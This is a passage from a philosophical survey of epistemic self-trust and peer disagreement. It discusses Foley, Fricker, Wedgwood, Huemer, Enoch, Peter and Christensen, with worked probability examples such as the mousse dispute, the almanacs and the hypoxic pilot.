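4. So I should trust other people's opinions, unless I have a specific reason not to.

The claim about similarity is empirical. I use my eyes, memory and reasoning to learn that other people have much the same faculties, and that I got most of my basic concepts and assumptions from them. The argument therefore doesn't give me reason to trust every possible thinker, such as an alien whose mind works in some unknown way.

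Foley calls his conclusion universalism and contrasts it with two less trusting policies. Suppose a stranger at a bus stop tells you that the last bus has gone. An epistemic egotist never takes anyone's word for anything. An epistemic egoist would believe her only with evidence that she knows about the buses. A universalist believes her unless there is reason to doubt her.

Foley doesn't think a universalist must also give the stranger's opinion equal weight in a dispute. According to Gelfert, he holds that if your opinion conflicts with mine, mine defeats the initial reason yours would have given me. I can still rationally defer to you, but only if I have special reasons to think you are better placed to judge. So the stranger gives me a reason to believe the bus has gone if I have no view about it, but not if I already believe it is late.

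You have more reason to trust your friend at the restaurant than the stranger, because you know her record at sums. You know it independently of any argument about self-trust, so her answer carries weight even without the initial credibility that Foley grants to everyone. Even if his argument fails, you still have to decide how to take her record into account.

### Does consistency require it?

Fricker rejects Foley's argument and holds that people should trust others only where they have evidence that those others are reliable. She points out that "I trust my own faculties" could mean that I believe they are reliable or merely that I use them, and she examines the argument on each reading.

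If I believe that I am reliable and that certain features of mine explain why, I should expect anyone else with those features to be reliable too. Fricker accepts this principle but doubts that it justifies much trust in others. Normal human faculties make people reliable about basic matters, such as whether they have bodies or what is in front of them, but being reliable about what happened at an important meeting or which laptop is the best value on a small budget takes training, care or having been in the right place. A shared education might support trust in people who had the same education, but not in strangers generally.

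She adds that our reasons for trusting others usually don't depend on comparing them with ourselves. I can trust my doctor because she went to an excellent medical school, even though I didn't go there and couldn't diagnose anything. Gelfert raises a related worry that modern societies may be too fragmented for people to have very similar intellectual backgrounds. Yet people from different cultures seem to learn remarkably well from one another's reports. If so, similarity of background can't be the main reason those reports deserve belief.

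Someone could also use their faculties without having any view on whether they are reliable. Consistency would then have to apply directly to what people do, through a rule such as "treat like cases alike". Fricker imagines a schoolteacher who finds several pupils have stolen from the stationery cupboard. She isn't sure the offence deserves punishment, but if she punishes one of them she must in fairness punish them all. Fricker thinks this rule applies because the teacher owes the pupils equal treatment. By contrast, if I accept chocolate today and refuse it tomorrow for no reason, I am capricious, but nobody has a complaint against me. Even if I owe other people respect, Fricker replies that respect for a person isn't evidence that what they say is true, and that only considerations bearing on its truth can be reasons to believe it. Robert Pasnau's suggestion that self-trust has value in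 itself faces the same objection.

In Fricker's best example, a predator is chasing you and the only way across a ravine is a rickety bridge. You run across it without any evidence that it will hold. If you survive, you can consistently refuse to cross other bridges that look equally rotten, because nothing is forcing you onto them. Similarly, you have to rely on your own faculties, but you can usually decline to rely on someone else's.

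This is a good reply to Foley, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to favour their own judgment, because having to rely on something isn't evidence of how it compares with the alternatives. Suppose there are two equally rotten bridges over the ravine, and you can reach only one. You have to cross that one, but that gives you no reason to think it is the stronger of the two.

Part of the difficulty is that "trust" can change its meaning between the premises and the conclusion. Dormandy (2020), in *Epistemic Self-Trust*, observes that philosophers often treat self-trust as mere reliance on faculties such as memory, but treat trust in other people as something richer, which includes supposing that they care about what you need and holding them to certain expectations. A memory can't care about anyone, but Dormandy argues that we also trust ourselves in the richer sense, because we can care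 about our own need for knowledge and hold ourselves to standards in meeting it. Foley's argument, however, requires only the thinner sense, in which trusting a person's opinion means believing what they believe because they believe it. The dispute with Fricker is about when that is reasonable.

### Parity for moral intuitions

*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* defends a stronger conclusion than Foley's for one kind of belief. In the paper, a moral intuition is a verdict that strikes you as true without being the conclusion of explicit reasoning. Two people have a brute conflict of intuitions if they know the relevant facts, neither has reasoned badly, and a moral claim strikes one of them as true and the other as false. The paper's central principle is that, other things being equal, knowing someone else has an intuition gives you as much initial reason to believe its content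 as having the intuition yourself would. It follows that people in a brute conflict should normally suspend judgment.

The paper rejects similarity between people as the basis for this principle, because trust based on similarity fails exactly where people differ. Suppose you and I have agreed about every moral question until today, and now we disagree about one. You may have thought me reliable, but only because I kept agreeing with what you took to be the moral facts, so our disagreement gives you a reason to think me less reliable. You could also say that this question has turned out to be unlike the others, so my record on them is no guide to whether I'm right about this one. The paper concludes that brute conflicts call for suspending judgment only if other people's intuitions have the same standing as one's own from the start.

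The paper borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit to show that an intuition can't have special standing just because it is mine. My body is failing, and surgeons will transplant half of my brain into another body. The resulting person will have my memories and character, and I know that a certain moral claim will strike him as true. If my own future intuitions count as evidence for me because they are mine, I now have a reason to believe that claim. But the surgeons may also transplant the other half into a third body. On one common theory of personal identity, I survive only if exactly one later person continues my mental life, so if both operations succeed, neither patient is me. I would then lose my reason to believe the claim when I learned of the second operation, even if the claim will strike both patients as true, which is hard to accept.

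Perhaps how much reason I have to trust someone depends on our psychological connection, which comes in degrees and can hold between different people. The paper replies that believing what someone tells you also creates a psychological connection with them. Suppose I accept one claim after another from a speaker I have no reason to believe. On this view, each claim I accept would connect me more closely with her and so give me slightly more reason to accept the next, but believing her without reason can't justify believing her later.

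These cases are persuasive against the idea that being me, or being connected with me, is itself a sign of truth. But they don't show that I must trust the intuitions of someone I know nothing about. Like Wedgwood, a person could agree that identity is irrelevant and still think there is an important difference between having an intuition and knowing that somebody has one.

### The opposite inference

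In *The moral evil demons* (2010), Wedgwood defends this special trust by arguing that a person's own intuitions can guide their reasoning more directly than other people's can. If it strikes me that torturing suspects is wrong, this intuition can lead me directly to believe that it is, without any premise about how reliable I am. Before your intuition can guide me, I have to believe that you have it, perhaps because you tell me, and then decide what your having it indicates. Wedgwood holds that what is rational for me to believe depends on my own mental states, which include my intuition and my belief about yours, but not your intuition itself. He infers that I may trust my intuitions without independent evidence that they are reliable, and that I am not required to extend this trust to yours.

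*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* points out two consequences of the view. If I could somehow reason directly from your intuition, I would be entitled to do so. And my own past intuitions lose their privilege, because I can now access them only through memory.

Michael Huemer (2011), in *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*, also thinks there is a basic difference between self and other. If something appears to you to be so, and you have no specific grounds for doubt, you have some justification for believing it, but merely learning that it appears so to someone else gives you none. Huemer supports this with a regress argument. If you needed evidence that your appearances were reliable before you could trust any of them, you could never begin, because you would have to collect that evidence through other appearances. Requiring evidence of other people's reliability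 creates no such regress, because you can check it using your own appearances.

Huemer thinks other people have largely earned your trust. When someone seems to see a squirrel, there is nearly always a squirrel there, and you have plenty of evidence that people are equally reliable about many other things. In some areas they are more reliable than you, and you should sometimes defer to them. So although his theory is egoistic about where justification starts, he thinks people should in practice behave much as if it weren't.

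He allows that two people could know all of each other's evidence, each recognise that the other is justified, and still disagree, because neither has evidence that the other is reliable. But he thinks this seldom happens, and that more often we have good reason to trust other people's judgments and refuse out of attachment to our own. He also objects to siding with yourself in every dispute. Truth isn't relative to the observer, so if two people's intuitions often conflict, at most one of them can be reliably right. If you always prefer your own, you imply that your intuitions are the most reliable in the world.

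Huemer's version shows that a person can start from their own appearances alone and still end up giving a peer's opinion equal weight. To favour his own side against someone he knows to be equally reliable, Wedgwood also needs the difference in how the two intuitions reach him to affect how much they count.

### Does the route of evidence affect its weight?

A difference in route can certainly matter, because indirect evidence can go wrong on the way. As Gelfert points out against Foley, we learn about other people's opinions mostly from what they say, and they may lie or mislead us. Suppose you and a friend each answer a yes-or-no question, you are each right 80 percent of the time, and your errors are independent. You know your own answer directly, but hers comes over a bad telephone line that sometimes turns a yes into a no or a no into a yes, regardless of whether she was right. The formula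 for disagreements gives these results:

| How often the line transmits her answer correctly | How often the answer you hear is right | Chance you are right when it differs from yours |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 95 percent of the time | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 75 percent of the time | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the line is bad enough, you should ignore what you hear and stay at 0.80. But in this table, the indirectness has no effect of its own. Even when the line is perfect, you learn her answer only through a belief about what she said, and it still counts exactly as much as yours.

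A defender of Wedgwood could object that answers over a telephone aren't like intuitions, which make a claim seem true to the person who has them. The best test is therefore a case in which one intuition is present and an equally good one is not. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* describes such a case, based on a puzzle by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, but the body of one person standing on it would stop the trolley. You read the description carefully, and it strikes you that you may divert the trolley. You go out for a cigarette and think about other things. When you come back and reread the description just as carefully, it strikes you that you may not.

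Only your present intuition can guide your reasoning directly. The earlier one is now a fact you remember about a person, yourself. But directness seems to give the present intuition no extra weight. If it did, you could side with that intuition, yet it seems plain that you should suspend judgment, since nothing suggests that you judged better after the cigarette than before it.

Wedgwood might say that the change of mind shows that your intuitions about the puzzle are unreliable, because either the earlier intuition or the later one must be wrong. But the same is true when two people have conflicting intuitions about it, and he doesn't want to say that they must always suspend judgment.

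Wedgwood has a better example of his own. Suppose he learns that he will one day find it admirably tough-minded of the police to torture people suspected of serious crimes. He would take this as a sign that his moral sensibility will deteriorate, and it would be odd to give his future intuition as much weight as his present one. The paper agrees with him about the case but explains it differently, using an idea of Christensen's. One of the two selves must have gone badly wrong. Wedgwood knows a great deal about his present self and can rule out many obvious sources of bias, but he knows nothing about what will happen to him later. This gives him a reason to think the future intuition is less reliable. In the trolley case, he would know that only a cigarette came between his two intuitions.

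The paper also concludes from the trolley case that people should trust their past and future intuitions by default, without evidence of reliability. The case doesn't quite establish this, because you know a lot about the person you were ten minutes ago, including how carefully you read the puzzle. Huemer could say that this knowledge is already evidence that your earlier self was reliable. Either way, the remembered intuition counts as much as the present one, and Wedgwood's step fails when you know that the two are equally reliable.

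His claim that rationality depends on one's own mental states doesn't justify the step. My beliefs that you disagree with me and that you are as reliable as I am are also my mental states, so a theory that makes rationality depend on my mental states has to take them into account. I also can't count my intuition once for its directness and again for my good record, because that would count the same evidence twice.

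Wedgwood's asymmetry has more force when I have no independent information about your reliability, as is often the case in moral disagreements. I can check your sums with a calculator, but your moral intuitions only against other moral views, starting with my own. Elga's rule about how much weight to give a peer doesn't help much if I can't tell whether you are a peer.

Schafer (2015), in *How Common is Peer Disagreement?*, defends what he calls the Rational Symmetry View, which he derives from a natural conception of testimony and a basic entitlement to trust our own faculties. If the view is correct, he says, the important question is often whom you should treat as a peer, not how you should respond to a peer's disagreement. Self-trust limits whom you may count as a peer, so you may have fewer peers than philosophers tend to assume. This could help you with a stranger about whom you know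 only that their moral intuitions differ from yours, but not at the restaurant, where your friend's record has already established them as a peer.

However, keeping your belief in that situation favors your own judgment over the stranger's. Suppose you remain 90 percent confident that a policy is unjust, and the stranger believes it is just. You must be at least 90 percent confident that she is mistaken, although your only evidence against her is that she disagrees with you.

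## Does seeing a peer as wrong justify trusting that peer less?

Enoch would say that your evidence against the stranger includes your reasons for thinking the policy unjust, as well as her disagreement with you. If the policy is unjust, she has got a moral question wrong. In *Not just a truthometer*, he uses this thought to argue that you should normally trust a peer less once you find that they disagree with you. He tries to derive a difference between you and your peer from the fact that you can't avoid using your own judgment. He doesn't claim that your opinion counts for more because it is yours.

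### The argument for demotion

Lee, in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, sets out the argument using a dispute about dessert. Lee and a friend, Solomon, are eating chocolate mousse in a café. Lee thinks it contains a chocolate called Guanaja 70%, and Solomon thinks it contains Caraïbe 66%. After many earlier conversations, each regards the other as equally well informed about chocolate and equally good at judging it. In Lee's place, you could reason as follows:

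1. You can't form a view about Solomon's reliability without using your own judgment.
2. So a significant part of your evidence about his reliability is his record as it appears to you. Each answer of his that you judge correct is evidence that he is reliable, and each answer you judge incorrect is evidence that he isn't.
3. You have concluded that the mousse contains Guanaja, and he denies it, so he now appears to you to be wrong.
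4. Unless you have a special reason to doubt yourself on this occasion, such as having drunk more than he has, you should now trust him less than you trust yourself.

Demotion means lowering your estimate of a person's reliability because of the answer they gave. It would be odd never to do it. You probably came to regard Solomon as a peer because he kept saying things about chocolate that you thought were true. If his apparent successes raised your trust in him, an apparent failure should be able to lower it.

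Formal models of testimony work the same way. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You become slightly more confident that it is flat, but you also consider the speaker less reliable than before. The paper cites empirical evidence that people do adjust their trust this way when they can't check a report directly.

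However, you don't always judge a peer's record by how often they agreed with your first answer. At the restaurant, a calculator settled your earlier disagreements with your friend. You used your own judgment to read the display, but you judged that you had been wrong as often as she had. So in your own view of the past, her disagreeing with you is no more a sign of her mistakes than of yours. The second premise helps Enoch more when there is nothing like a calculator to settle disagreements, as with many moral questions, because you then have little except your own verdicts to measure other people's against. But in those cases you also have the least evidence that your own verdicts are right.

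### Two reasons for demoting someone

Foley holds that your own opinion can defeat a conflicting one because, in words Christensen quotes, "by my lights, the person has become unreliable." The obvious objection is that by the other person's lights, you have become unreliable too. Enoch answers this objection by distinguishing two reasons you might have for trusting Solomon less.

Enoch holds that you demote Solomon because "he denies that it is Guanaja, and it is Guanaja". That reason implies that Solomon has made a mistake, and it doesn't count against you. Similarly, a teacher who reads in a pupil's essay that Paris is in Belgium marks it wrong because Paris is in France, not because she and the pupil have different beliefs about Paris. Enoch concedes that if your reason were instead "he denies that it is Guanaja, and I believe that it is", the disagreement would count equally against you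 both.

The distinction fits Moran's account of transparency. Once you have settled what is in the mousse, you reason from a conclusion about the mousse, not from a fact about your own mind. The distinction also explains how Enoch can favour your side of the dispute without saying that a belief is more likely to be true because it is yours.

Enoch concludes that seeing a peer as wrong is a reason to trust her less, though not to ignore her. The Independence rule defended by Christensen forbids you to use this reason. According to Lee, Enoch accepts that using it begs the question against the peer, but replies that doing so is unproblematic and is needed to prevent radical scepticism.

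Setting aside everything another person disputes before judging him might lead to scepticism. Christensen imagines meeting a man in an aluminium foil hat who says he saw Elvis in his morning waffle and learned from him that most people are deluded. This man disputes nearly everything you believe. If you set all of that aside, you have almost nothing left to judge him by, and so no independent grounds for thinking that you are the better judge.

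Christensen's solution is that you should move towards a critic only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think they are as well informed as you are and as likely to have reasoned correctly. If you instead had to move towards a critic unless you had independent reason to think yourself the better judge, you would have to revise most of your beliefs when you met the man in the hat. Under Christensen's rule, you can keep those beliefs without using them as premises against him, because you have no good independent reason to think he is as well placed to judge as you are. You have plenty of reason to think this of your friend at the restaurant. If Christensen is right, you can avoid scepticism without begging the question, and Enoch needs some other justification for using p against a peer whose record you know to be good.

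### Can your peer do the same to you?

Christensen agrees that when your friend's answer seems wrong to you, you have some evidence that she has made a mistake. He adds that her disagreement is also evidence that you have made one, since you judged her equally reliable. So if you demote her, you should demote yourself as well. According to Lee, Gurpreet Rattan develops the point by noting that anyone can use Enoch's argument. Solomon can reason that it is Caraïbe, that you deny it, and that he should therefore trust you less. You can see from your own standpoint that he can do this.

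Enoch replies that the objection depends on confusing two reasons for trusting Solomon less. If your reason were that the two of you disagree, you would have to trust yourself less too. But your reason is that he is wrong, which, from your point of view, isn't true of you.

Lee thinks this reply fails, because Christensen and Rattan never relied on a bare difference of belief. They described each person as judging the other to be wrong, and you can recognise that this is Solomon's view of you. Lee supports this by pointing to how people argue. You try to persuade Solomon that the mousse contains Guanaja. If you thought he was merely mistaken about his own opinion, you would try to persuade him that he already believes it does. So you must realise that he thinks you are wrong about the chocolate.

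Enoch is right that the two reasons are different. Someone who knew from the recipe that the mousse contained Guanaja would demote only Solomon. But you haven't read the recipe. You have reached a conclusion that may be mistaken, and Solomon's answer bears on whether it is. If the mousse contains Caraïbe, then "he denies that it is Guanaja, and it is Guanaja" was false, and you only thought you had a reason to demote him. So how far you may demote him depends on how confident you are entitled to be that it is Guanaja.

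### Peter on what self-trust allows

The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that having to rely on your own faculties doesn't justify trusting them more than other people's. She accepts that your trust in others depends on your trust in yourself, because you use your own faculties to decide whom to trust. But this explains how trust arises and doesn't settle how much trust is reasonable. Like Fricker, she thinks you may rely on your faculties without evidence that they are reliable, since you can't avoid it, but she denies that you may therefore believe they are reliable. Without that belief, you can't use your own verdicts as the standard for judging Solomon's.

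On Peter's account, self-trust is a practical stance of relying on your faculties and having a positive attitude towards doing so. You need not believe that they work well, just as you can trust a friend to remember an agreement without believing that she will. The justification is also mainly practical, since people can't act sensibly without forming beliefs about their circumstances.

That justification no longer holds when you have evidence that you have trusted yourself too much. Suppose you have ranked the applicants for a job and then remember reading about the effects of implicit bias on hiring. You should stop and ask whether bias affected your ranking. Suppose instead that another panel member, whom you normally consider as good a judge as yourself, has ranked first the applicant you ranked last. Peter thinks you should stop and ask the same sort of question.

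Peter also uses this account against Pasnau. He concedes that a peer's disagreement gives you reason to change your mind, but he thinks the value of self-trust can permit you to give the peer's view significantly less weight than your own. Peter agrees that self-trust is valuable, but she argues that its aim is truth, so its practical benefits can't outweigh evidence that your faculties have gone wrong.

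#### The two lists

Peter's dispute with Schafer shows how easily people can go wrong when they measure others against themselves. Schafer imagines that you have a list of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and you know that each answer is 95 percent likely to be correct. You then receive a second list that you know nothing about, and it disagrees with the first on five questions. Schafer concludes that the second list is less reliable than the first. Peter replies that the second list might be perfect, since you should expect the first to contain about five mistakes.

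She could have made a stronger claim. If the two lists make their mistakes independently, a perfect second list would agree with the first on about 95 questions, while one that was only 95 percent reliable would agree on about 90 or 91. Exactly five disagreements are about four times as likely if the second list is perfect as if it is only as reliable as the first. Each disagreement counts against the second list, but the 95 agreements outweigh the five disagreements.

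Schafer admits that his argument fails if you are entitled to start with as much confidence in other people as in yourself. The calculation shows a problem even without that entitlement, because you can start by trusting only your own list, compare a stranger's list with it, and find evidence that the stranger's is better.

#### A reply on Enoch's behalf

Enoch's paper came out years before Peter's objection, but Lee suggests how Enoch might answer it. Peter views the dispute from outside. If she came to the café and heard your answer and Solomon's, she would know only that two equally good judges disagreed and would have no reason to side with either. But you have tasted the mousse and can compare it with the chocolates you know. Enoch grants that Solomon may be right, but thinks your direct evidence, as you see it, supports the conclusion that Solomon is wrong. Lee therefore proposes that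 demoting Solomon could be rational given your first-person evidence, though not given an observer's.

This answers part of Peter's objection. You can conclude that the mousse contains Guanaja without a belief about your own faculties, and if it does, Solomon is wrong. But even from the first-person standpoint, you have evidence besides the taste of the mousse, because you also know something about how often you misidentify chocolate.

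### Knowing that you make mistakes

Lee bases a further objection on this knowledge. You can recognise from your own standpoint that you are fallible about chocolate, so you should consider that you and Solomon may disagree because you made a mistake. Your past conversations suggest that he is as reliable as you are, so you should think him no more likely than you to have made the mistake. Lee points out that Enoch describes a peer's apparent record as only "a significant part" of your evidence, yet seems to argue as if it were the only relevant evidence you had.

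Drunkenness sometimes gives a person reason for self-doubt, but everyone nearly always has reason to think themselves fallible. Lee considers whether Enoch could restrict his argument to people who don't know that they make mistakes and can't see that their opponent thinks they are wrong. This version might succeed, but it would apply to hardly anyone.

Lee is right that Enoch hasn't shown you should trust Solomon less than yourself. But your fallibility doesn't rule out trusting him less than you did before. If you know you might be wrong, your credence in Guanaja should be below 1. As long as it is above one half before Solomon speaks, his denial is some evidence that he is a worse judge than you had thought. Enoch's fourth step requires more, because it compares Solomon with you. If you have lowered your opinion of yourself too, you can think less of Solomon than you did before without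 ranking him below yourself.

### How far should your trust fall?

A calculation can show what demotion involves. Neither Enoch nor his critics offer it, and the figures are invented. Suppose your peer is either a good judge, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50 percent of the time, and you think these possibilities equally likely. On average, you expect her to be right 70 percent of the time. You have a credence of 0.7 in some claim p, and she denies p. In 1,000 situations like this, she would deny p in 420:

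| | p is true | p is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a good judge and denies p | 35 | 135 | 170 |
| She is a guesser and denies p | 175 | 75 | 250 |
| Total | 210 | 210 | 420 |

Since p is true in 210 of the 420 cases, your credence in p should fall from 0.7 to 0.5. She is a good judge in 170 of the 420, so your credence that she is a good judge should fall from 0.5 to 0.4. You have demoted her because she denied something you thought was probably true, as Enoch recommends. You are also now exactly undecided about p, as the Equal Weight View recommends.

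An observer with no opinion about p may be equally unsure about the two of you, thinking each of you as likely to be a guesser as a good judge, whatever the other is. When you affirm p and your peer denies it, the observer stays at 0.50 on p, but the chance that each of you is a good judge falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Two good judges seldom disagree, so a disagreement suggests that at least one of you is a guesser, without indicating which. If you know no more about your own reliability than the observer does, you should lower your trust in yourself as much as your trust in your peer. In that case, Enoch is right that the disagreement counts against your peer, and Christensen is right that it counts just as much against you.

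The result changes if you are more confident of p before she speaks:

| Your credence in p before she denies it | Your credence in p afterwards | Chance that she is a good judge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

If you start with no view about p, her denial is no evidence about her reliability. If you start with a credence of 0.9 in p, you remain fairly confident of p and trust her much less. Even if you were certain of p, you should still think there is about a one in six chance that she is a good judge who has made a mistake.

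So people who disagree about equal weight can agree that you should trust your peer less, but they disagree about whether you may start with a credence of 0.9. If you have checked your reasoning twice, and you are right nine times in ten when you do this, then 0.9 matches your known reliability and a defender of equal weight can accept it. But if your reasons seem to support 0.9, and you are right only seven times in ten when your reasons seem this strong, the Equal Weight View requires you to start at 0.7. Kelly's Total Evidence View would let you start higher if your reasons really do support 0.9.

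Enoch's distinction doesn't settle this question. You can count a peer's disagreement about p against them only as strongly as you are entitled to believe p, and the distinction doesn't determine how strongly you are entitled to believe it. A rule tying your confidence to your track record would give an answer, but it would need a separate defence. Enoch says that the right response to a disagreement depends on whether your background credences are justified, and that there is very little to say about peer disagreement in general.

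If you were entitled to 0.9 only because your reasons impressed you, you could also trust your peer even less each time she disagreed with you. This is the pattern Elga's bootstrapping objection is about.

### Demotion without extra weight

You can even come to trust another source less than your own in general and still give the two equal weight on the disputed question. Christensen shows this with almanacs. Suppose 98 percent of the facts are correct in 99 percent of almanacs. The remaining almanacs come from Acme, a publisher that does no research, and only 1 percent of their facts are correct. Your almanac comes from a publisher you know, and you are sure that about 97 percent of its facts are correct, the average for all almanacs. You then meet a stranger whose almanac contradicts yours on one fact.

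Before the disagreement, you had no reason to expect either almanac to be more accurate, so you should think each equally likely to be right about that fact. But if the stranger's almanac is wrong, there is about one chance in three that it is an Acme, whereas if yours is wrong, it is still a good almanac with a rare mistake in it. The chance that the stranger has an Acme therefore rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent, and the accuracy you should expect of the stranger's almanac falls from 97 percent to about 82 percent. If you now looked up a different fact and the almanacs disagreed again, you should favour yours. But you can't use the lower estimate to settle the original dispute in your favour. You reached that estimate by assuming that the two almanacs were equally likely to be right about the original fact, so you would be counting one disagreement twice.

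Further disagreements do make a difference. If the stranger's almanac contradicts yours on all of the next 16 facts you look up, it is almost certainly an Acme, and you should go back to trusting yours even about the first fact. Christensen uses the example to explain a disagreement in a graduate seminar on meteorology. A student you hardly know seems sensible but rejects one of your views, and you become much less confident of it. The student then rejects two dozen more of your views on largely unrelated questions. Two competent meteorologists would hardly ever disagree so much, so one of you is probably hopeless at the subject. If you had good reason beforehand to be surer of your own basic competence than of a stranger's, you should conclude that it is probably the student.

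You can reach this conclusion without breaking the Independence rule, because you use the number of disagreements and what you already knew about your own competence, and never assume that you are right about any disputed question. But the argument depends on knowing more about yourself than about the stranger. Someone who knew the same things about both of you would have no reason to take your side.

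#### What you know about yourself

People usually know some things about themselves that they don't know about others. Christensen, borrowing a term from Jennifer Lackey, calls this "personal information". He illustrates it with a variation on the restaurant case. You work out the bill on paper, check it, and repeat the calculation several times on a reliable calculator, always getting $43. Your friend seems to do the same and announces $45. Many people think you should hardly lose any confidence, even though you considered her a peer.

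Christensen agrees, but he thinks you should argue from what could have caused such a strange disagreement, not from the answer being $43. An ordinary slip is very unlikely after so much checking. Your friend might be joking, lying for the sake of an experiment, or only pretending to press the buttons. You know you aren't doing any of these things, but you can't be as sure about her. You could have worked this out before you saw the bill, so it doesn't depend on your answer being $43.

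The same personal information barely matters when you both do the sum in your heads. Suppose each of you has a 5 percent chance of an ordinary slip, and you put the chance of something bizarre at 1 in 1,000 for her and 1 in 10,000 for yourself. If you disagree and one of you is right, the chance that you are right is only slightly above 0.50. If checking reduces the chance of an ordinary slip to one in a million for each of you, the chance that you are right rises to about 0.91. Your advantage over her is the same in both cases, but it matters much more when ordinary slips are very rare.

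Few real disputes resemble the carefully checked calculation, because people seldom argue about questions on which checking makes mistakes so rare. In ethics, politics or philosophy, an ordinary error of judgment is nearly always a more likely explanation for a disagreement than a practical joke. Machuca (2024) argues that people in real-life disputes have limited or inaccurate information about their own epistemic standing and their opponents', and that personal information and self-trust can therefore rarely justify favouring one's own view. You may be certain that you are sober and sincere but still know very little about whether bias has affected your judgment.

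## When should you correct your judgment as you would a faulty instrument?

A shortage of oxygen, like bias, can impair your judgment without your noticing. It is the strongest reason to look at part of your own mind from outside, because nobody else is involved and so you can't explain the problem away by trusting another person less.

### The impaired pilot

Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018) adapts a case of Elga's about a pilot, Aisha, who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials, gauges and maps support one answer to degree 0.99, but she has to do a complex calculation to find out which. She concludes that she has enough fuel, which is what the evidence supports. Then she realises that her altitude puts her at great risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. She knows that pilots who do this kind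 of reasoning at this altitude are right only half the time.

Schoenfield uses the term "calibrationists" for people who think Aisha's credence should now be 0.5. Their opponents, the steadfasters, think it should stay at 0.99, because the state of her brain has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. This view is more extreme than the steadfast view of disagreement, which says only that you may sometimes keep your credence.

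Aisha's calculation is correct, but she seems to have reason to doubt it. A hypoxic pilot can feel perfectly normal, and a pilot who had botched the calculation would find it just as convincing. Aisha could argue that she has plainly worked out the right answer, so the thin air can't have affected her, but a pilot with the wrong answer could say the same. The Independence rule is meant to block this kind of reply in disagreements. Schoenfield notes that Aisha still seems to have reason for doubt even if, unknown to her, she is immune to hypoxia.

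The warning differs from more familiar reasons for doubt. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, contrast such warnings with learning that a red light is shining on a wall that looks red. The light breaks the usual connection between the wall's appearance and its colour, whereas thin air doesn't affect how well the gauges indicate the fuel. An engineer on the ground who received the same readings and did the calculation herself could be 0.99 confident of the answer, even if she knew Aisha's altitude.

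Philosophers therefore disagree about what the warning does. Chen and Worsnip list several proposals. Some think it undercuts Aisha's evidence after all, as the red light does. Others think it bars her from using that evidence, that it requires her to set aside her own assessment of it, or that it gives her a reason to suspend judgment that isn't itself evidence.

### The calibration rule

Under the simplest calibration rule, your credence in a conclusion should match how reliable you expect to be on judgments of that kind. By this rule, Aisha's credence should be 0.5. If she were flying lower, where pilots get such calculations right 80 percent of the time, it would be 0.8.

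White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* draws out a worrying implication of treating your own judgment as an instrument. It seems you can't reasonably trust your convictions over someone else's unless you already have reason to think you are more likely to be right. In many disputes about politics or philosophy, people have no such reason. White appeals to probability to suggest that our position may not be as bad as it seems.

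Schoenfield's later paper *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* cites White, among others, for the idea that learning an instrument is useless should undo any change in confidence you made because of it. Suppose you are 0.8 confident that the wall next door is red. You look, it seems red, and you become more confident. If you then learn that your colour vision is no better than chance, you should go back to 0.8, because you still have the grounds you had before you looked.

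The simplest calibration rule goes wrong because it ignores these starting odds. Suppose Aisha knows that 95 percent of flights like hers have enough fuel. At her altitude, her calculations are right 70 percent of the time, whether or not there is enough, and today she calculates that there isn't. The rule tells her to be 0.7 confident that she will run out. In 1,000 such flights, she would correctly calculate that she was short of fuel on 35 of the 50 that really were short. But she would also reach that conclusion by mistake on 285 of the other 950. Only 35 of her 320 alarming results would be correct, or about 11 percent. (She should still land, since 11 percent is far too high a risk of running out of fuel over the Pacific.)

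So the rule needs to use how often you are right when you reach this particular conclusion, given everything else you know. This makes White's predicament less severe, because doubts about one piece of reasoning don't affect your independent evidence. But it doesn't help someone whose only grounds are the reasoning in doubt. If Aisha had no idea beforehand whether the tank held enough fuel, her confidence would still end up at 0.5.

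### Christensen's thermometer models

In *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, Christensen (2016) proposes a more flexible rule that can make such allowances. In his example, Carmen learns from an impeccable source that Karla went to a party if and only if Kayla didn't, and that either Kayla went or Layla and Lola both did. Carmen concludes, correctly, that if Layla didn't go, neither did Karla. She then discovers that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people get this sort of puzzle wrong 20 percent of the time. She has taken it before and made mistakes at that rate while feeling clear-headed. Christensen thinks her credence in that conclusion should fall to about 0.8.

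Under the Simple Thermometer Model, Carmen should set aside her reasoning about the party and treat her becoming confident as an instrument reading. Her final credence should match how likely her conclusion is, given that reading, the drug, and whatever else she knows about her reliability.

Correcting your judgment can mean becoming more confident. Christensen imagines a forecaster who is 0.6 confident of rain tomorrow and then learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts. Because she is planning a picnic and hopes it stays dry, she should become more confident of rain. To make this correction, she needs to know which way she tends to err, not just how reliable she is in general. Similarly, the owner of a thermometer needs to know that it reads too high in direct sunlight.

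You can follow the model and still hold an unreasonable belief. Christensen's example is Dan, who takes the same drug, gets the puzzle wrong and becomes extremely confident of the opposite conclusion. When he learns about the drug, he lowers his confidence to 0.8. He has corrected for the drug properly, but the two facts about the party still prove his conclusion wrong. Christensen concludes that rationality requires being a good thermometer as well as treating yourself as one.

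The model also doesn't cover someone who knows about the drug before she sees the puzzle. Christensen's example, Elena, may never become confident, and so may have no reading to correct. He therefore suggests an Idealized Thermometer Model, which starts from the credence that the evidence really supports and corrects it for the thinker's reliability. On this model, the answer for Elena is the same as for Carmen, and Dan's belief is irrational.

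Critics may object that nobody could follow the idealized model, because Dan can't tell from the inside that he needs a different answer from Carmen's. Christensen replies that people can always misjudge what their evidence supports, but should still believe what it supports.

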